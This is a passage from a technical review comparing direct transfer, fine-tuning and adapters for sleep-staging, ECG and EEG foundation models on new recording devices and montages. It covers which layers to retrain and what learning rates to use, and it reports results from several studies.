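| Target dataset | Direct transfer | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
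| DOD-H | 84.4% | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| DOD-O | 79.2% | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| Montreal archive | 78.7% | 81.1% | 82.5% |
| SHHS | 76.3% | 79.2% | 80.0% |
| Sleep-EDF | 75.2% | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| MESA | 74.9% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| MrOS | 72.6% | 74.1% | 75.6% |
| CAP | 64.9% | 71.8% | 73.8% |
| Average | 75.8% | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Direct transfer reached 97% of the from-scratch score on average, and it beat training from scratch on DOD-H, which has only 25 nights. Fine-tuning improved on direct transfer on every dataset, by 0.7 points on DOD-H and 8.9 on CAP. But fine-tuning on only a few nights initially lowered the score on DOD-H, MrOS and MESA.

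The 97% is measured against the same small network, which has about 180,000 weights. A larger network, XSleepNet2, reached 82.3% after training on SHHS, though the test covered only 30% of the participants. RobustSleepNet without retraining scored six points lower.

U-Sleep gave similar results, with a macro-F1 of 73% to 82% on eight datasets that Perslev and colleagues had kept out of training. In two of these datasets, five experts had scored every night. The researchers compared each expert with the consensus of the other four, and U-Sleep with the consensus of the best four. On the 25 healthy sleepers, U-Sleep matched the best expert at 79%. On the 55 people with sleep apnoea, U-Sleep scored 76% and the best expert 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best networks trained on these two datasets scored 80% and 75%, respectively.

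### Does every site need its own fine-tuning?

Perslev and colleagues conclude that a clinic should be able to use a broad network without retraining it. They see retraining as a major barrier to using automatic staging because it needs labelled nights, technical skill, time and special hardware. Guillot and Thorey say most sleep clinics cannot afford methods that need local training. On this view, having a working system matters more than losing two or three points, which may be less than the difference between two experts scoring the same night.

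Fine-tuning on local recordings can improve a pretrained network's performance at a new site. Fiorillo and colleagues had 8,884 recordings from Bern, covering the full range of sleep disorders. U-Sleep, which they had trained on 12 public studies, scored 72.5% there without retraining and 77.3% after fine-tuning. A network trained from scratch scored 77.6%, so with thousands of local nights the pretrained weights saved computing time but did not raise accuracy. The patients and scorers were also new, so it is unclear how much of the roughly five-point improvement from fine-tuning came from adapting to the equipment.

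Fine-tuning on Bern also made the network worse on the public datasets. Its average there fell from 76.5% to 70.2%, almost the same as that of the network trained only on Bern (69.9%). Fine-tuning therefore specializes a broad network to one hospital, and a second hospital should start again from the original weights.

The two sides are partly talking about different equipment. The unseen datasets in these tests came from ordinary sleep studies with electrodes in standard positions, which resemble recordings a broad network has trained on. The results are therefore little guide to performance on an ear strip or a forehead band. The SLEEPYLAND networks did well on a headband, but only after Salfi and colleagues had added a mastoid reference. On F3-F4, the gain from retraining was too large to give up, but the network in that experiment had trained on one channel from one centre. Nobody has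 reported the same test for a network trained as broadly as U-Sleep.

Part of the gain from training on local data may also come from learning the scorer's habits, which vary widely. When Guillot and Thorey evaluated direct transfer on DOD-H against each of the five scorers separately, macro-F1 ranged from 71.6% to 81.2%, compared with 84.6% against the consensus.

Direct transfer from a broad network is a sensible default for a standard montage if a small audit finds no large drop in performance. A device with an unusual derivation will probably need fine-tuning.

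### What sleep foundation models changed

U-Sleep learned from sleep-stage labels, while the largest recent sleep models, known as foundation models, learn mostly from unlabelled recordings. Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, pretrained SleepFM on more than 585,000 hours of recordings from about 65,000 people. SleepFM processes each channel separately, then uses attention to merge channels of the same kind (brain and eye, heart, muscle, or breathing). It is trained to make the groups' summaries agree for the same moment of the same night. If a channel is missing, its group has fewer members.

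For staging, the researchers froze SleepFM and trained a small recurrent network on its output. It reached mean F1 scores of 70% to 78% on four datasets, in the same range as U-Sleep. On two datasets outside its training data, it scored 68% and 55%. The much larger training set has therefore not clearly improved staging accuracy, but it has made other tasks possible, such as estimating the future risk of 130 conditions from one night's recording.

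Shuai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OSF*, asked what makes this kind of pretraining work. They collected 166,500 hours of recordings from nine public datasets and gave every model the same 12 inputs, filling absent channels with zeros. Existing sleep models did much worse at staging when the brain and eye channels were missing, which is partly unavoidable because those channels carry most of the evidence.

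They then silenced a random half of the channels in each pretraining sample. To compare versions, they used linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only one final layer on labels. The table gives the AUROC for four-class staging on MrOS, which they had kept out of pretraining.

| Pretraining method | Hide stretches of time | Hide channels | Hide both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR (matches two altered copies of an epoch) | 81.4% | 94.8% | 96.7% |
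| DINO (one copy of the network learns from another) | 93.6% | 96.4% | 97.3% |

Hiding channels helped both methods, even though the test recordings had no missing channels. Accuracy with this recipe also kept rising as the researchers added data, while SleepFM's design stopped improving on one test set once it had a tenth of the corpus.

The fully fine-tuned network scored 97.9% on staging, slightly better than the 96.9% of a network trained from scratch on labels. The gain was larger for arousals, which are brief awakenings that staging usually misses, at 94.6% compared with 88.4%. *Stanford Sleep Bench* (2025) compared pretraining methods on 17,467 recordings from one clinic and found that several of them performed about equally well at staging. A researcher who only needs sleep stages therefore has little reason to prefer one of these methods over another.

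A varied pretraining set can still include few channels. Shuai and colleagues kept the channels that most of their datasets shared, so their models were trained on only two scalp derivations, C3-A2 and C4-A1. F3-F4 would be a new channel for these models, as it was for TinySleepNet. Shuai and colleagues also resampled everything to 64 samples a second, which removes any signal above 32 Hz.

*SemPSG* (September 2026) presents a sleep model that uses the meaning of each channel as an input instead of treating channels as interchangeable. *Comparative Analysis of State-of-the-Art Foundation Models for Sleep Analysis* (September 2026) tested several models on MESA and found that accuracy was consistently lower with a wearable-compatible set of channels. It also found that pretraining on sleep data transferred well to MESA. SleepFM's pretraining included 1,747 MESA recordings, so good results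 on MESA with its published weights would be weak evidence of how well it works on new equipment.

### Hospital ECG models on home devices

The gap between recording devices is wider for ECG models, because hospitals record twelve leads and most home devices record one or two. Coppola and colleagues fine-tuned seven published foundation models on 12-lead hospital recordings, then ran them without further training on recordings from a handheld device and an adhesive patch. Six of the models need zeros in place of the missing leads, and the seventh, ST-MEM, needs an input specifying which leads are present.

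AUROC ranged from 41.3% to 80.8% on the handheld device and from 48.1% to 70.4% on the patch. A high score on twelve leads did not guarantee a high score on these devices. ECG-CPC had the best average on the hospital benchmarks, 89.7%, but scored 59.4% on the handheld recordings. The researchers also measured the effect of missing leads alone by removing leads from hospital recordings. With one or two leads left, the models lost between 11.9 and 34.9 points on average.

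The RELAY model does not need a fixed set of leads. It cuts each recorded lead into short segments and treats them as the nodes of a graph. It links segments that come from the same lead or that cover the same moment in different leads. A missing lead makes the graph smaller, so its signal does not have to be filled in. During pretraining on 9.2 million ECGs, RELAY received a random selection of one to twelve leads each time.

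RELAY scored 87.6% on the handheld recordings and 81.5% on the patch, and it lost 7.7 to 13.0 points with one or two leads. Its score with all twelve leads, 88.0%, was unremarkable. ECG-JEPA detected atrial fibrillation slightly better than RELAY on the handheld recordings (87.6% against 86.1%).

RELAY also differs from the other models in size, data and training method, so this comparison doesn't show that omitting leads caused the advantage. Coppola and colleagues therefore pretrained one version of RELAY with absent leads omitted and an otherwise identical version with zeros in their place. They then trained a single final layer for each on 12-lead recordings and tested it with one or two leads, either omitting or zero-filling the rest.

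With all twelve leads present, the versions scored within 0.2 points of each other. With fewer leads, using zeros in both pretraining and testing lowered scores by 5.6 to 6.4 points compared with omitting the absent leads in both. Using zeros only in pretraining lowered them by 0.5 to 1.2 points, so most of the loss came from using zeros at test time. Even the version pretrained on zeros scored 4.4 to 5.8 points higher when absent leads were omitted at test time. A detached electrode also produces a flat line, so a network given zeros cannot tell a lead that was never recorded from one that shows no activity.

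The matched test used one network design and six diagnoses of rhythm and conduction, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models. The advantage of omitting missing channels over zeroing them probably does. Steglich and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which six EEG foundation models also tolerated omitted electrodes better than zeroed ones.

Decision thresholds transferred much worse than rankings. For each model, Coppola and colleagues chose the threshold that gave 90% specificity on 12-lead recordings, so it wrongly flagged 10% of people without atrial fibrillation. They applied the same threshold to the handheld and patch recordings. On the handheld recordings, four of the seven published models flagged almost everyone as having atrial fibrillation, and the other three detected at most 11% of the people who had it. RELAY detected 98.7% of the people who had it, but its specificity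 was 41.4%, so it wrongly flagged nearly six in ten of the people who didn't. On the patch recordings, RELAY's specificity was 72.9%.

A researcher can reduce this problem without labelled device recordings by choosing the threshold on hospital recordings, using only the lead that the device records. With thresholds chosen on lead I, balanced accuracy for atrial fibrillation on the handheld recordings was 79.9% for ECG-JEPA and 73.7% for RELAY. With 12-lead thresholds, ECG-JEPA's balanced accuracy had been close to chance.

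Networks can also be trained for fewer leads. In a 2021 competition that Coppola and colleagues cite, the entrants knew the leads in advance and trained for them, and their scores with two leads differed by less than 2% from their scores with twelve. Two leads therefore contain most of the information needed for those diagnoses. However, both test sets came from hospital equipment, and earlier networks trained on lead I from hospital recordings lost accuracy on smartwatches and handheld devices.

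### EEG models and the readout

Steglich and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on an EEG foundation model's output for one montage would still work when some electrodes were missing. They used four models that accept many montages. One task was to tell whether people's eyes were open or closed, using 128-channel recordings from 100 participants. The other was to tell imagined left-hand movements from imagined right-hand movements, using 62-channel recordings from 52 participants.

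When the classifier was trained and tested on the same montage, the number of channels made no clear difference, so the smaller montages still captured the necessary information. When the montage changed between training and testing, CBraMod's scores fell a little and LUNA's fell more, especially for imagined movements, where the relevant signal comes from a few electrodes over the motor areas.

The most useful result comes from comparing two ways of reading out REVE. One used REVE's own attention layer to combine all the channels into a single summary. The other averaged the output within ten fixed regions of the scalp, so each number given to the classifier always described the same region. Although the encoder was the same, the attention summary lost the most accuracy of any setting, while the regional averages were among the most stable. An attention layer recomputes its weights from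 whatever channels are present, so its summary can shift when electrodes are missing.

The researchers also measured how much each model's output changed when they removed channels, but this was a poor guide to accuracy. CBraMod's accuracy held up well even though its output changed most, while LUNA's accuracy dropped even though its output changed less. Accuracy therefore still has to be tested on labelled data. The experiment removed channels from good recordings, so it doesn't cover different amplifiers or poor electrode contact, and neither task was sleep staging.

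### The mix of pretraining data

Pretraining on more datasets usually helps in sleep staging, but one good dataset can come close. On the seven datasets other than MESA, RobustSleepNet averaged 95.5% of the from-scratch score after training on MESA alone and about 97% after training on seven datasets. Thapa and colleagues report a larger gain, about 10 points in macro-F1, from using several datasets for pretraining and fine-tuning.

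Mixing data sources did serious harm in one ECG study. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) pretrained a network called CAPE on more than five million ECGs from Boston, Nashville, Brazil and Shanghai. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar outputs for two ECGs from the same patient and different outputs for ECGs from different patients. They then trained small classifiers on CAPE's output to predict age and sex, which every dataset records.

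When the researchers trained and tested a classifier on the same dataset, pretraining on the mixture was best, with an average error of 7.86 years for age, against 8.19 to 8.40 for pretraining on a single source. But a classifier trained on the Boston recordings was off by 24 years on the Brazilian recordings and by 14.5 years on the Shanghai ones, even though the pretraining had included both. A map of the network's output showed separate clusters for each source. The researchers attribute this mainly to recording hardware, because the output also grouped by device type within the Brazilian data.

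The likely reason is that contrastive learning allows a shortcut. In most training batches, two ECGs from different machines must come from different patients, so the network can separate them by recognising the machine. Khattak and colleagues largely prevented this by filling each batch with recordings from only one source. The age error fell to 7.93 years in Brazil and 7.24 in Shanghai, and the AUROC for sex rose from 59.8% to 92.7% in Brazil and from 65.2% to 93.5% in Shanghai.

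Recognising the recording machine helps a network less when it is trained on sleep-stage labels, because every machine records all five stages. This may be why training on data from mixed sources has helped sleep networks so consistently. Researchers considering a contrastive foundation model should check how its developers composed the training batches, not just how many hospitals supplied the data.

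### Criteria for a choice

The first criterion is channel similarity. If the device records standard positions, U-Sleep or AnySleep can run on its recordings without adaptation, and AnySleep is the better choice when there is no eye channel. If the derivation is unusual, the best candidate is a network trained on an electrically similar one, such as a pair of neighbouring electrodes for an ear strip. For a home ECG device, a model that can leave out missing leads is preferable to one that needs them filled with zeros.

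**Variety of source equipment** matters most when there will be little or no fine-tuning. The number of different derivations, amplifiers and scoring centres, together with the spread of ages and disorders, is a better measure of variety than the number of datasets. Label quality also matters. When Guillot and Thorey trained on DOD-O, the average macro-F1 on the other datasets was 66.2% using the consensus of several scorers and 57.7% using the labels of only one of the five scorers.

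**Model size** was a poor predictor of performance in the ECG comparison. RELAY, with 7.1 million weights, beat models with 87 to 97 million on the device recordings, and the 97-million-weight HuBERT-ECG scored 61.2% on the handheld device. However, Shuai and colleagues found that larger sleep models improved with more pretraining data. Large models are also slower. On one graphics processor, ECG-JEPA took about 10 milliseconds per recording and RELAY took about 0.1 with a single lead. Even AnySleep, which takes up about 12 megabytes, may be too demanding for a low-power wearable.

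The advantage of a foundation model over an ordinary supervised network depends on how many labeled cases are available. Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for generalizable electrocardiogram interpretation*, built one of each from hospital ECGs. Both reached an AUROC of 98.3% at outside hospitals on 77 common diagnoses. When distinguishing two types of an inherited rhythm disorder, with only 127 cases, the foundation model reached 93.1% and the supervised network 85.3%.

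**Documented preprocessing** is essential because researchers can match their recordings to the network's inputs only if its developers have published the sampling rate, filters and scaling. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues had trouble transferring their supervised network until they compared the frequency content of their own recordings with that of the UK Biobank, a large volunteer study. The British recordings had extra activity below 1 Hz and a spike at 50 Hz from the mains. Filtering the slow activity where needed, flattening the mains spikes and rescaling the amplitude significantly improved results across datasets. The released code is a better source for preprocessing details than the paper, as the bug in U-Sleep's derivations showed.

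When several candidates pass these checks, a short trial of fine-tuning is a better way to choose between them than direct transfer alone. In Radke and colleagues' experiment with the ear grid, the combination of pretraining and grid channels that scored highest after fine-tuning had scored lower than two others before it.

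## Fine-tuning: which layers to retrain and with what settings

Fine-tuning a network for a small target cohort takes six steps.

1. Load the pretrained weights and give the new recordings the same preprocessing as the source data.
2. Choose which weights to update and freeze the rest.
3. Set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step can move a weight. Most guides recommend a lower rate than in pretraining.
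4. Divide the labelled patients into a training group and a validation group, keeping all of one person's nights in the same group.
5. Train on the first group and regularly check accuracy on the second.
6. Stop when accuracy on the validation patients stops rising, and keep the weights from the best check.

The patients for the final test form a third group and play no part in any of these steps.

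As before, let θ be all the weights and θ′ the ones that can change. Fine-tuning searches for the θ′ that minimises

E(θ′) = −(1/L) Σ log p(y | x; θ′, θ_frozen) + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the stage y assigned by the scorer, and L is the number of epochs in each window. The sum covers every epoch in every training window from the target cohort. The last term discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength. Pretraining minimises the same formula over the source dataset with every weight free. The frozen weights still help to compute p, so training has to fit the free weights to the frozen layers' outputs.

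Most of the studies below use the Adam optimiser, which moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step. Phan, Chén and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Transfer Learning for Single-Channel Automatic Sleep Staging with Channel Mismatch*, fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.0001 on recordings from 15 people, most with two nights each. If a night has about 960 epochs, one pass through the data covers roughly 29,000 overlapping windows, or 900 steps of 32 windows, and can move a weight by at most about 0.09. At a rate of 0.001 the limit would be 0.9, which is larger than most weights in a trained network, so a high rate can overwrite the results of pretraining.

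Phan and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0001, the value they had used for pretraining. They allowed up to ten passes through the training data but stopped after 50 steps without improvement on the four people used for validation. Fifty steps is about 6% of a pass, so a run could end before the network had processed every night once. Stopping early also keeps the weights close to their pretrained values.

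### Adapting one network to twenty new people

In this experiment, Phan and colleagues pretrained SeqSleepNet, the predecessor of SeqSleepNet+, on C4-A1 recordings from the 200 Montreal sleepers, then adapted it to 20 people aged 25 to 34 from the Sleep-EDF dataset. They adapted it separately to the EEG channel Fpz-Cz and to a horizontal eye channel. Each person was the test case once, with 15 of the others used for training and four for validation.

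| Weights trained on the 20 people's data | Fpz-Cz: accuracy | Fpz-Cz: macro-F1 | Eye channel: accuracy | Eye channel: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct transfer) | 81.2% | 74.6% | 51.1% | 42.5% |
| Output layer | 81.6% | 74.9% | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Output and sequence layers | 85.2% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| Output and feature layers | 85.4% | 79.9% | 80.1% | 73.5% |
| All layers | 85.5% | 80.0% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
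| All, from random weights (from scratch) | 82.2% | 74.1% | 78.5% | 68.3% |

On the Fpz-Cz EEG channel, accuracy was one point lower with direct transfer than with training from scratch, and retraining the output layer recovered less than half of that point. Retraining one more block of layers added almost four points. On the eye channel, retraining the output layer alone raised accuracy by 22 points but left it five points below training from scratch.

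Phan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning has to include the "feature-learning" parts of the network, among which they count the sequence layers. Retraining the sequence layers worked nearly as well as retraining the feature layers, even on the eye channel. Frozen feature layers trained only on brain signals could therefore still extract usable features from eye movements, provided that the layers after them could adapt. Retraining the feature layers, the sequence layers or all layers gave results within one point of each other in accuracy and two points in macro-F1, which is too close to rank them with 20 people.

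Compared with training from scratch, fine-tuning all layers raised macro-F1 by 5.9 points on both channels but accuracy by only 3.3 and 2.3 points, so the rarer sleep stages gained most. N1 is one of these stages. In a follow-up study, Phan and colleagues fine-tuned the sequence and output layers and reached an F1 score for N1 of 50.9% on Fpz-Cz, compared with 37.1% from scratch.

The Sleep-EDF volunteers were younger on average than the Montreal sleepers, and experts had scored all their nights by an older manual that splits deep sleep into two stages. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from adapting to the people and the scoring, as well as to the new channel.

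### Why SeqSleepNet+ and DeepSleepNet+ needed different layers

The follow-up study compared the same four choices of layers in two networks. SeqSleepNet+ needed its feature layers, its sequence layers or both retrained in every test. When the signal type stayed the same, DeepSleepNet+ often did as well with only its output layer retrained as with more layers retrained, and sometimes better. Retraining only the output layer did much worse when the source was a brain channel and the target an eye channel, and the ear strip was another exception.

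Phan and colleagues attribute this to the networks' different inputs. DeepSleepNet+ learns filters for the raw voltage, and the researchers suggest that these filters remain useful on another EEG channel and that only the way the network combines them has to change. SeqSleepNet+ takes an image of frequencies over time as input, and its learned features seem to fit the new channel slightly less well. The researchers inferred this from accuracy and did not compare the features.

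How the networks' layers are connected may matter too. DeepSleepNet+ has a shortcut that adds each epoch's feature vector to the output of the recurrent layers, so its output layer also receives information that has not passed through those frozen layers. The output layer of SeqSleepNet+ receives only what the recurrent layers produce.

A network whose features transfer well does not necessarily perform better. On Fpz-Cz, fine-tuned DeepSleepNet+ reached 84.4% and SeqSleepNet+ 85.2%. SeqSleepNet+ also performed better on average in all three target cohorts.

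In the same study, fine-tuned SeqSleepNet+ reached 81.7% on the Sleep-EDF eye channel after pretraining on eye recordings and 80.0% after pretraining on EEG. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 67.2% and 51.1%. A researcher who can fine-tune therefore loses little by starting from a network trained on a different kind of signal.

Phan and colleagues recommend using cross-validation to choose which layers to retrain, which means repeating the fine-tuning with different patients held out each time.

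### The case for retraining only the last layers

In *Comparison of deep transfer learning algorithms and transferability measures*, Waters and Clifford (2022) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, recommending retraining the last layers (the "head") as the most robust method. Their target data were 75 nights of recordings from 24 healthy volunteers, made with a commercial sensor that uses two forehead electrodes (AF7-Fpz). They tested a small convolutional network of their own and DeepSleepNet, on which DeepSleepNet+ is based. They pretrained both on C3-M2 recordings (or the equivalent) from each of six hospital datasets, which covered 11,561 people in total.

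Much of the disagreement comes from what they compared. Their main rivals to head retraining were methods that try to make the source and target data look alike inside the network:

- CORAL transforms the source features so that they vary together in the same way as the target features.
- Subspace alignment does something similar after compressing both sets of features.
- Deep domain confusion (DDC) adds a penalty during training whenever the two sets of features differ.

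Head retraining did best in up to 63.9% of cases, but against these methods. Full fine-tuning was only a side test.

Waters and Clifford's accuracies for the small network fit Phan and colleagues' results fairly well. In both studies, retraining only the final layer was not enough. In Waters and Clifford's study, training from scratch gave 77.0%, retraining only the final layer gave slightly less, and retraining the whole network gave 77.3%. Retraining the final layer together with the nearest convolutional layer and the normalisation layers beside it beat training from scratch. The best result in the study, 80.0%, came from CORAL with these four layers retrained. DDC, which also updates the feature layers, was the only method that significantly beat retraining the final layer alone.

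The two studies disagree about full fine-tuning, which beat training from scratch by 3.3 points on Fpz-Cz but only 0.3 on the forehead sensor. The learning rate is one possible reason. Waters and Clifford used the same settings for retraining as for pretraining, with an initial rate of 0.001, ten times that of Phan and colleagues. A higher rate lets the pretrained weights drift further, which should do the most harm when every layer is retrained. The derivation could be another reason. AF7 and Fpz sit close together, so the subtraction cancels much of the signal that a network trained on C3-M2 has learned to use. Nobody has varied the rate and the derivation separately, so the cause is still unclear.

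On DeepSleepNet, no transfer method beat training from scratch, which reached 74.5%. Waters and Clifford retrained only its output layer and suggest that this could not compensate for how much the deeper network had learned from the source data. This is consistent with Phan and colleagues' finding that output-layer retraining also fell short for DeepSleepNet+ on the ear strip. Retraining the output layer may be enough when moving from one standard scalp derivation to another, but not when moving to two neighbouring electrodes.

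Waters and Clifford also tested whether quick calculations on the features could predict which method would be most accurate. The best measure had an absolute correlation of 0.53 with accuracy, so it may help to shorten a list of candidates but can't replace testing them.

### Matching the layers to the kind of change

Researchers who work on image classifiers have proposed a rule they call surgical fine-tuning, which is to retrain the part of the network closest to where the data changed. This means retraining the first layers when the input changes, for example through blur or noise, and the last layers when the meaning of the labels changes.

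The argument is easy to follow if the network is written as g(f(x)), where f stands for the early layers and g for the later ones. Suppose a new device turns the signal x into d(x). If retraining can find early layers f′ with

f′(d(x)) = f(x)

then the later layers receive exactly what they received during pretraining, and g can stay as it is. For a device that multiplies every voltage by k, dividing the first layer's weights by k is enough. If the equipment is the same but the new scorers draw the line between N1 and N2 elsewhere, f is still correct and only g has to change.

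The rule suits small cohorts because the first layers usually have few weights. In the ECG network of Vavaroutas and colleagues, the first convolutional layer has 192 weights and the fifth has 655,872. Data from a dozen patients can constrain the first layer far better than the fifth.

The sleep studies only partly support the rule. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, retraining the feature layers gave almost the same accuracy as retraining the sequence layers, although the change was in the input. In Bizzego and colleagues' heartbeat study, retraining only the last layers raised the scores on both devices.

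Later layers can compensate when the early layers still produce different outputs for different stages. The invented filter outputs max(0, h − 50) for a slow wave of height h. When the wave shrinks from 80 to 15 µV, the filter outputs zero for both deep and light sleep, and no later layer can tell them apart from its output. A second filter with a threshold of 5 µV would output 10 for the shrunken wave and zero for anything smaller than 5 µV. The later layers then only have to learn to treat 10 as they previously treated 75. Real networks have many filters with different thresholds, so some outputs usually still differ between stages.

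The rule also assumes that f′ exists. If the device never recorded the information, for example because a chin channel is missing, the early layers can't recreate it, and the later layers have to learn to use other evidence.

### When the number of channels changes

The first layer has separate weights for each channel, so a researcher whose recordings have a different number of channels can replace it with a new layer of the right size. The new layer starts from random weights and needs training.

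In *Deep transfer learning for improving single-EEG arousal detection*, Olesen, Jennum and colleagues (2020) tested this on detecting arousals (brief awakenings). Their network took two EEG channels, two eye channels and a chin channel. Its first layer mixes the five inputs into five new signals, and its second has weights for each of those signals, so both layers depend on the number of channels. The researchers replaced them with layers for one EEG channel, C3 measured against the opposite mastoid, and trained the modified network on 400 new people from a study of older men. They tested every version of the network on people drawn from another 500.

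| Version | Channels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 5 | 0.694 |
| New first two layers, all layers trained | 1 | 0.682 |
| Trained from scratch | 1 | 0.659 |
| New first two layers, all others frozen | 1 | 0.642 |

Full fine-tuning worked almost as well with one channel as with five, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch mainly because it detected more arousals (recall of 0.676 against 0.624).

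Training only the new layers gave the lowest score, even though the change was in the input. The frozen layers had learned to use eye and muscle signals, and two new layers probably can't produce those from one scalp channel. This shows the risk of freezing every layer after a replaced input, but it is not a clean test of surgical fine-tuning because the new layers started from random weights.

The experiment kept the patients and the recording set-up the same, so it tests only the number of channels. Its target cohort of 400 was also far larger than most researchers with a new device will have. Some of the gain over training from scratch may come from having more data, because the fine-tuned network learned from 800 people in total and the other network from 400.

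The output of new layers is close to random at first, so the error is large and the first training steps adjust the pretrained layers to suit that random output. Olesen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for all layers and suggest that a higher rate for the new layers than for the old ones might work better. Training the new layers alone for a pass or two through the data, then unfreezing the rest, also avoids the problem.

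### Small adapters on a frozen model

An adapter is a small trainable part added to a pretrained network whose own weights stay frozen. The learned channel mix in front of a foundation model is one example. When there are few patients, an adapter limits overfitting because only a small share of the weights can fit those patients' peculiarities.

CortexBridge, the adapter by Hong and colleagues that maps electrodes to brain regions, adds about 100,000 weights. CBraMod, one of the three models they tested, has 5 million. The input to the frozen model is

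X_model = P_raw(X) + tanh(η) · P_ctx(Z)

P_raw is an ordinary learned mix of the recorded channels X. Z is the recording after the adapter has mapped it to 300 brain regions and condensed these to 64 signals, and P_ctx fits Z to the model's channels. The gate η starts at zero, and tanh(0) is zero, so the frozen model at first receives only the ordinary mix. Training then adds as much of the signal from Z as lowers the error. This prevents a randomly initialized new layer from disrupting the model at the start of training.

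Hong and colleagues trained the ordinary mix and the classifier for two epochs, then trained everything except the frozen model for up to five more. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 for the shared parts and 0.0005 for the new path.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, puts the adapter inside the network's layers. It keeps a layer's weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + B · A

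The fifth layer of the ECG network mentioned above has a W of 1,280 by 512, or 655,360 weights. If B is 1,280 by 8 and A is 8 by 512, training adjusts 14,336 numbers, about 2% as many.

The drawback of an adapter is that the frozen model may fit the new task poorly. Hong and colleagues did not compare CortexBridge with full fine-tuning, and most of its gains were below one point. Other researchers compared a frozen CBraMod without an adapter to a fully fine-tuned one, and full fine-tuning gained considerably more on some tasks.

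### Full fine-tuning under changed montages

Dou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis*, pretrained a model, INCEPT, on about 11,000 hours of 19-channel clinical EEG. They adapted it to ten labelled datasets, using both linear probing, which keeps the model frozen, and full fine-tuning. The table gives the balanced accuracy, starting with the five datasets that have the same 19-channel montage as the pretraining data.

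| Task | Channels | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal EEG | 19 | 81.7% | 81.0% |
| Type of artefact | 19 | 58.3% | 61.5% |
| Mental stress | 19 | 62.1% | 59.7% |
| Depression | 19 | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| Type of dementia | 19 | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Sleep stages | 6 | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Seizures | 29 | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| Emotion (nine classes) | 32 | 76.5% | 84.8% |
| Emotion (five classes) | 62 | 46.9% | 47.1% |
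| Imagined movements | 64 | 59.0% | 63.7% |

Full fine-tuning lowered the score by 0.1 points on average on the five datasets with the pretraining montage. It raised the score on all five datasets with another montage, by 3.3 points on average. CBraMod gained 9 points on imagined movements and 2.4 on sleep stages.

This fits the idea that a changed montage needs deeper retraining, but the tasks also differed. Most of the 19-channel tasks concern clinical conditions, much like the archive used for pretraining, while recognizing emotions or imagined movements is a new kind of task. Either difference could explain why the frozen model fell short. For sleep staging, pretraining added little. SPaRCNet, a network that Dou and colleagues trained from scratch on the same six channels, reached 79.0%, less than a point below the fine-tuned INCEPT.

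*OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern across many models. After full fine-tuning, most EEG foundation models beat both ordinary networks used for comparison, but with the models frozen, only five beat the stronger of the two.

Full fine-tuning can also perform worse than keeping the model frozen. Kokate and colleagues compared the two in 109 combinations of model, task and channel mapping, and full fine-tuning scored more than one point lower in 28 of them. The largest drop was 22.8 points, for CBraMod with per-patient re-centring on clinical EEG events. Kokate and colleagues attribute the losses to using a single learning rate for the whole network, which can distort good features before the new parts have settled.

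Fine-tuning can also help a supervised sleep network that was pretrained on broad data. *Fully-automated sleep staging* (2026) describes a network pretrained on 19,236 recordings and fine-tuned on 339 more from two centres, mostly to cover people with Parkinson's disease and REM sleep behaviour disorder. Agreement with the scorers rose at both centres, and median kappa on a held-out dataset rose from 0.64 to 0.69. The held-out gain is encouraging because fine-tuning U-Sleep on one hospital had made it worse elsewhere. Training on two centres may have helped avoid this. The main change was in the patients, so the result is limited evidence about new equipment.

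### Letting the size of the shift choose the layers

ADAPTOOD, the ECG method by Vavaroutas and colleagues, tries to choose the number of layers automatically. It first estimates how far the new recordings lie from the pretraining data. It compresses the recordings to a single number each and calculates two distances. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the new data lie from the centre of the old, relative to the old data's spread, and the Hellinger distance measures how little the two distributions overlap. The program divides each by a fixed maximum and averages them into a score D. The number of layers to unfreeze, counted from the output end, is

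n = ½ · [(1 − D) · L + L · e^(−αD)]

Here L is the number of layers and α controls how quickly n falls as D grows. For a network of eight layers and α = 1, a mild shift with D = 0.2 gives n ≈ 6.5, and a severe shift with D = 0.8 gives n ≈ 2.6. The formula therefore gives fewer layers to retrain when the shift is larger, and the first layers stay frozen in the hardest cases.

The formula contradicts the paper's own statement that a low-confidence case should get more extensive fine-tuning. It also conflicts with surgical fine-tuning and with Phan and colleagues' eye-channel result, where the larger mismatch made retraining only one layer hurt performance much more. A researcher who wants to use the method should check which direction the code implements.

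Vavaroutas and colleagues pretrained a network to detect atrial fibrillation in single-lead ECGs, then fine-tuned it on at most 1,000 examples from each of several other datasets. On one ECG database, their method, ADAPTOOD, had a reported accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 81.8% for training from scratch and 80.3% for ordinary transfer with frozen early layers. The gain was smaller on another database, where ADAPTOOD reached 95.3% and the best competing method reached 94.0%.

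It is hard to credit the layer rule for this, because ADAPTOOD also uses LoRA and searches automatically for the best optimiser and learning rate. Accuracy on the first database fell from 92.2% to 88.2% without the search and to 89.8% without LoRA. No comparison used a fixed number of unfrozen layers or full fine-tuning with the same search, so the contribution of the shift estimate is unknown. The researchers also picked training examples at random and do not say they kept each patient's recordings together, so the same person may appear in both training and test data.

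Of these results, the benefit of searching for a good optimiser and learning rate carries over most easily. Ten trials improved performance by four points on one dataset, about as much as the choice of layers did on Fpz-Cz.

### Settings for a small cohort

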